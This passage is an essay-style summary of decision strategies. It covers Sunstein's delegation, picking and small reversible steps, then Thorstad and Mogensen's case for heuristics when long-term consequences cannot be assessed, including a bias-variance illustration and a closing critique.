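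Delegation transfers the effort of deciding to someone else. A friend of Sunstein's, a behavioral economist, hates deciding where to have lunch and asks Sunstein to choose. People can also delegate to their later selves by postponing a decision, which makes sense if they will know more by then. Delegation requires a trustworthy delegate to work well, and it can be unfair, as when one spouse leaves every decision about the children to the other.

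Picking means choosing without a reason, for example by tossing a coin. It suits a diner who would be happy with any of six dishes on a menu. Small, reversible steps are better when a large decision might have unexpected results. Sunstein cites computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which people tried to improve life in a simulated region, for example by drilling wells and taking better care of cattle. Most eventually caused disasters because they did not foresee how one change would affect the rest of the region. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps.

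Exceptions that each seem worthwhile can also add up to harm, as when single cigarettes or evenings of gambling become a ruinous habit. This is a separate reason to distrust apparent exceptions, because an agent can be right about today's gain and still overlook the effect on later choices. If breaking a rule tonight gains 2 but adds a 30% chance of a relapse that loses 10, the agent loses 1 on average. An act utilitarian can accept this reason, since a relapse is a consequence of the act.

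Sunstein recommends choosing the strategy that minimizes the combined burden of making decisions and making mistakes. He does not think anyone can measure all these burdens on one scale, since they include boredom, guilt and lost time. The choice of strategy often has to be quick too, or it would take as much effort as the decisions it is meant to simplify.

### Rules for consequences that nobody can assess

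Sunstein's advice assumes that people can roughly tell which strategies lead to more mistakes. This becomes doubtful if most of an act's value lies in the distant future. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, start from the view that, in most cases, effects on the long-term future determine nearly all of an option's expected value. For example, getting up early might help someone write a book that people will read for as long as they have read Plato's *Republic*, while sleeping in might prevent some distant disaster. Nobody knows which option is better in the long run, so it is unclear how anyone could choose rationally, and trying to work it out would take far too long.

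Thorstad and Mogensen reject several solutions. Gathering more evidence is itself an act with unknown long-term effects. With precise probabilities, the choice could depend on whether an option has a 10^−16 or a 10^−14 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people cannot tell such small probabilities apart. If agents instead used a range of probabilities and accepted any option that is best under at least one of them, even spending the day poisoning pigeons would be acceptable. Thorstad and Mogensen also don't believe that the unknown effects cancel out, because people usually have some evidence about the effects of their options, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that evidence balanced exactly.

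Thorstad and Mogensen propose asking how people should decide, rather than which option is best. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should build detailed models of the long-term effects. Someone with five hundred dollars should let a larger organization decide if possible, and otherwise compare a few options quickly. Someone wondering whether to get up should consider only the next few hours. For the last two cases, they recommend heuristics, which are simple rules that use only part of the available information.

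Heuristics save effort, and they can also be more accurate than complicated methods. The average squared error of a statistical model's predictions is

irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's predictions are off on average, and variance measures how much they would change if the model were fitted to different data. Suppose a simple model for predicting how long cars last has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4. Adding details such as the driver's weight might lower the bias to 1 but raise the variance to 20, because the model starts to fit accidental patterns. Leaving aside irreducible error, the expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, which is 9 + 4 = 13 for the simple model and 1 + 20 = 21 for the complicated one. Thorstad and Mogensen expect this problem to be severe in models of the distant future, because those models need many uncertain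 inputs.

Nobody can test this argument where it matters, on long-term effects. Researchers know who won past tennis matches, so they can show that a simple rule predicts the results well. But as Thorstad and Mogensen point out, nobody has observed the long-term effects of getting up early, which is a good reason to distrust elaborate models of them. It is also a reason to doubt that choices based on the next few hours turn out well in the long run. Long-term effects also weaken the argument from effort. If they determine nearly all of an act's value, they also determine nearly all of the value of the hour that a quick decision saves.

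Thorstad and Mogensen would answer that a procedure, such as Loeb's way of comparing Mainz and Lübeck, can be rational even when its result is not. But that does not show that anyone can recognize a good procedure without some idea of the results it usually produces.

A more modest defense is that nobody has reason to think an hour of modeling the distant future would improve the decision to get up, so spending the hour is pointless. That seems right, but it treats the unknown long-term effects of thinking longer and of deciding quickly as canceling out, which is very close to the assumption Thorstad and Mogensen rejected for the acts themselves.
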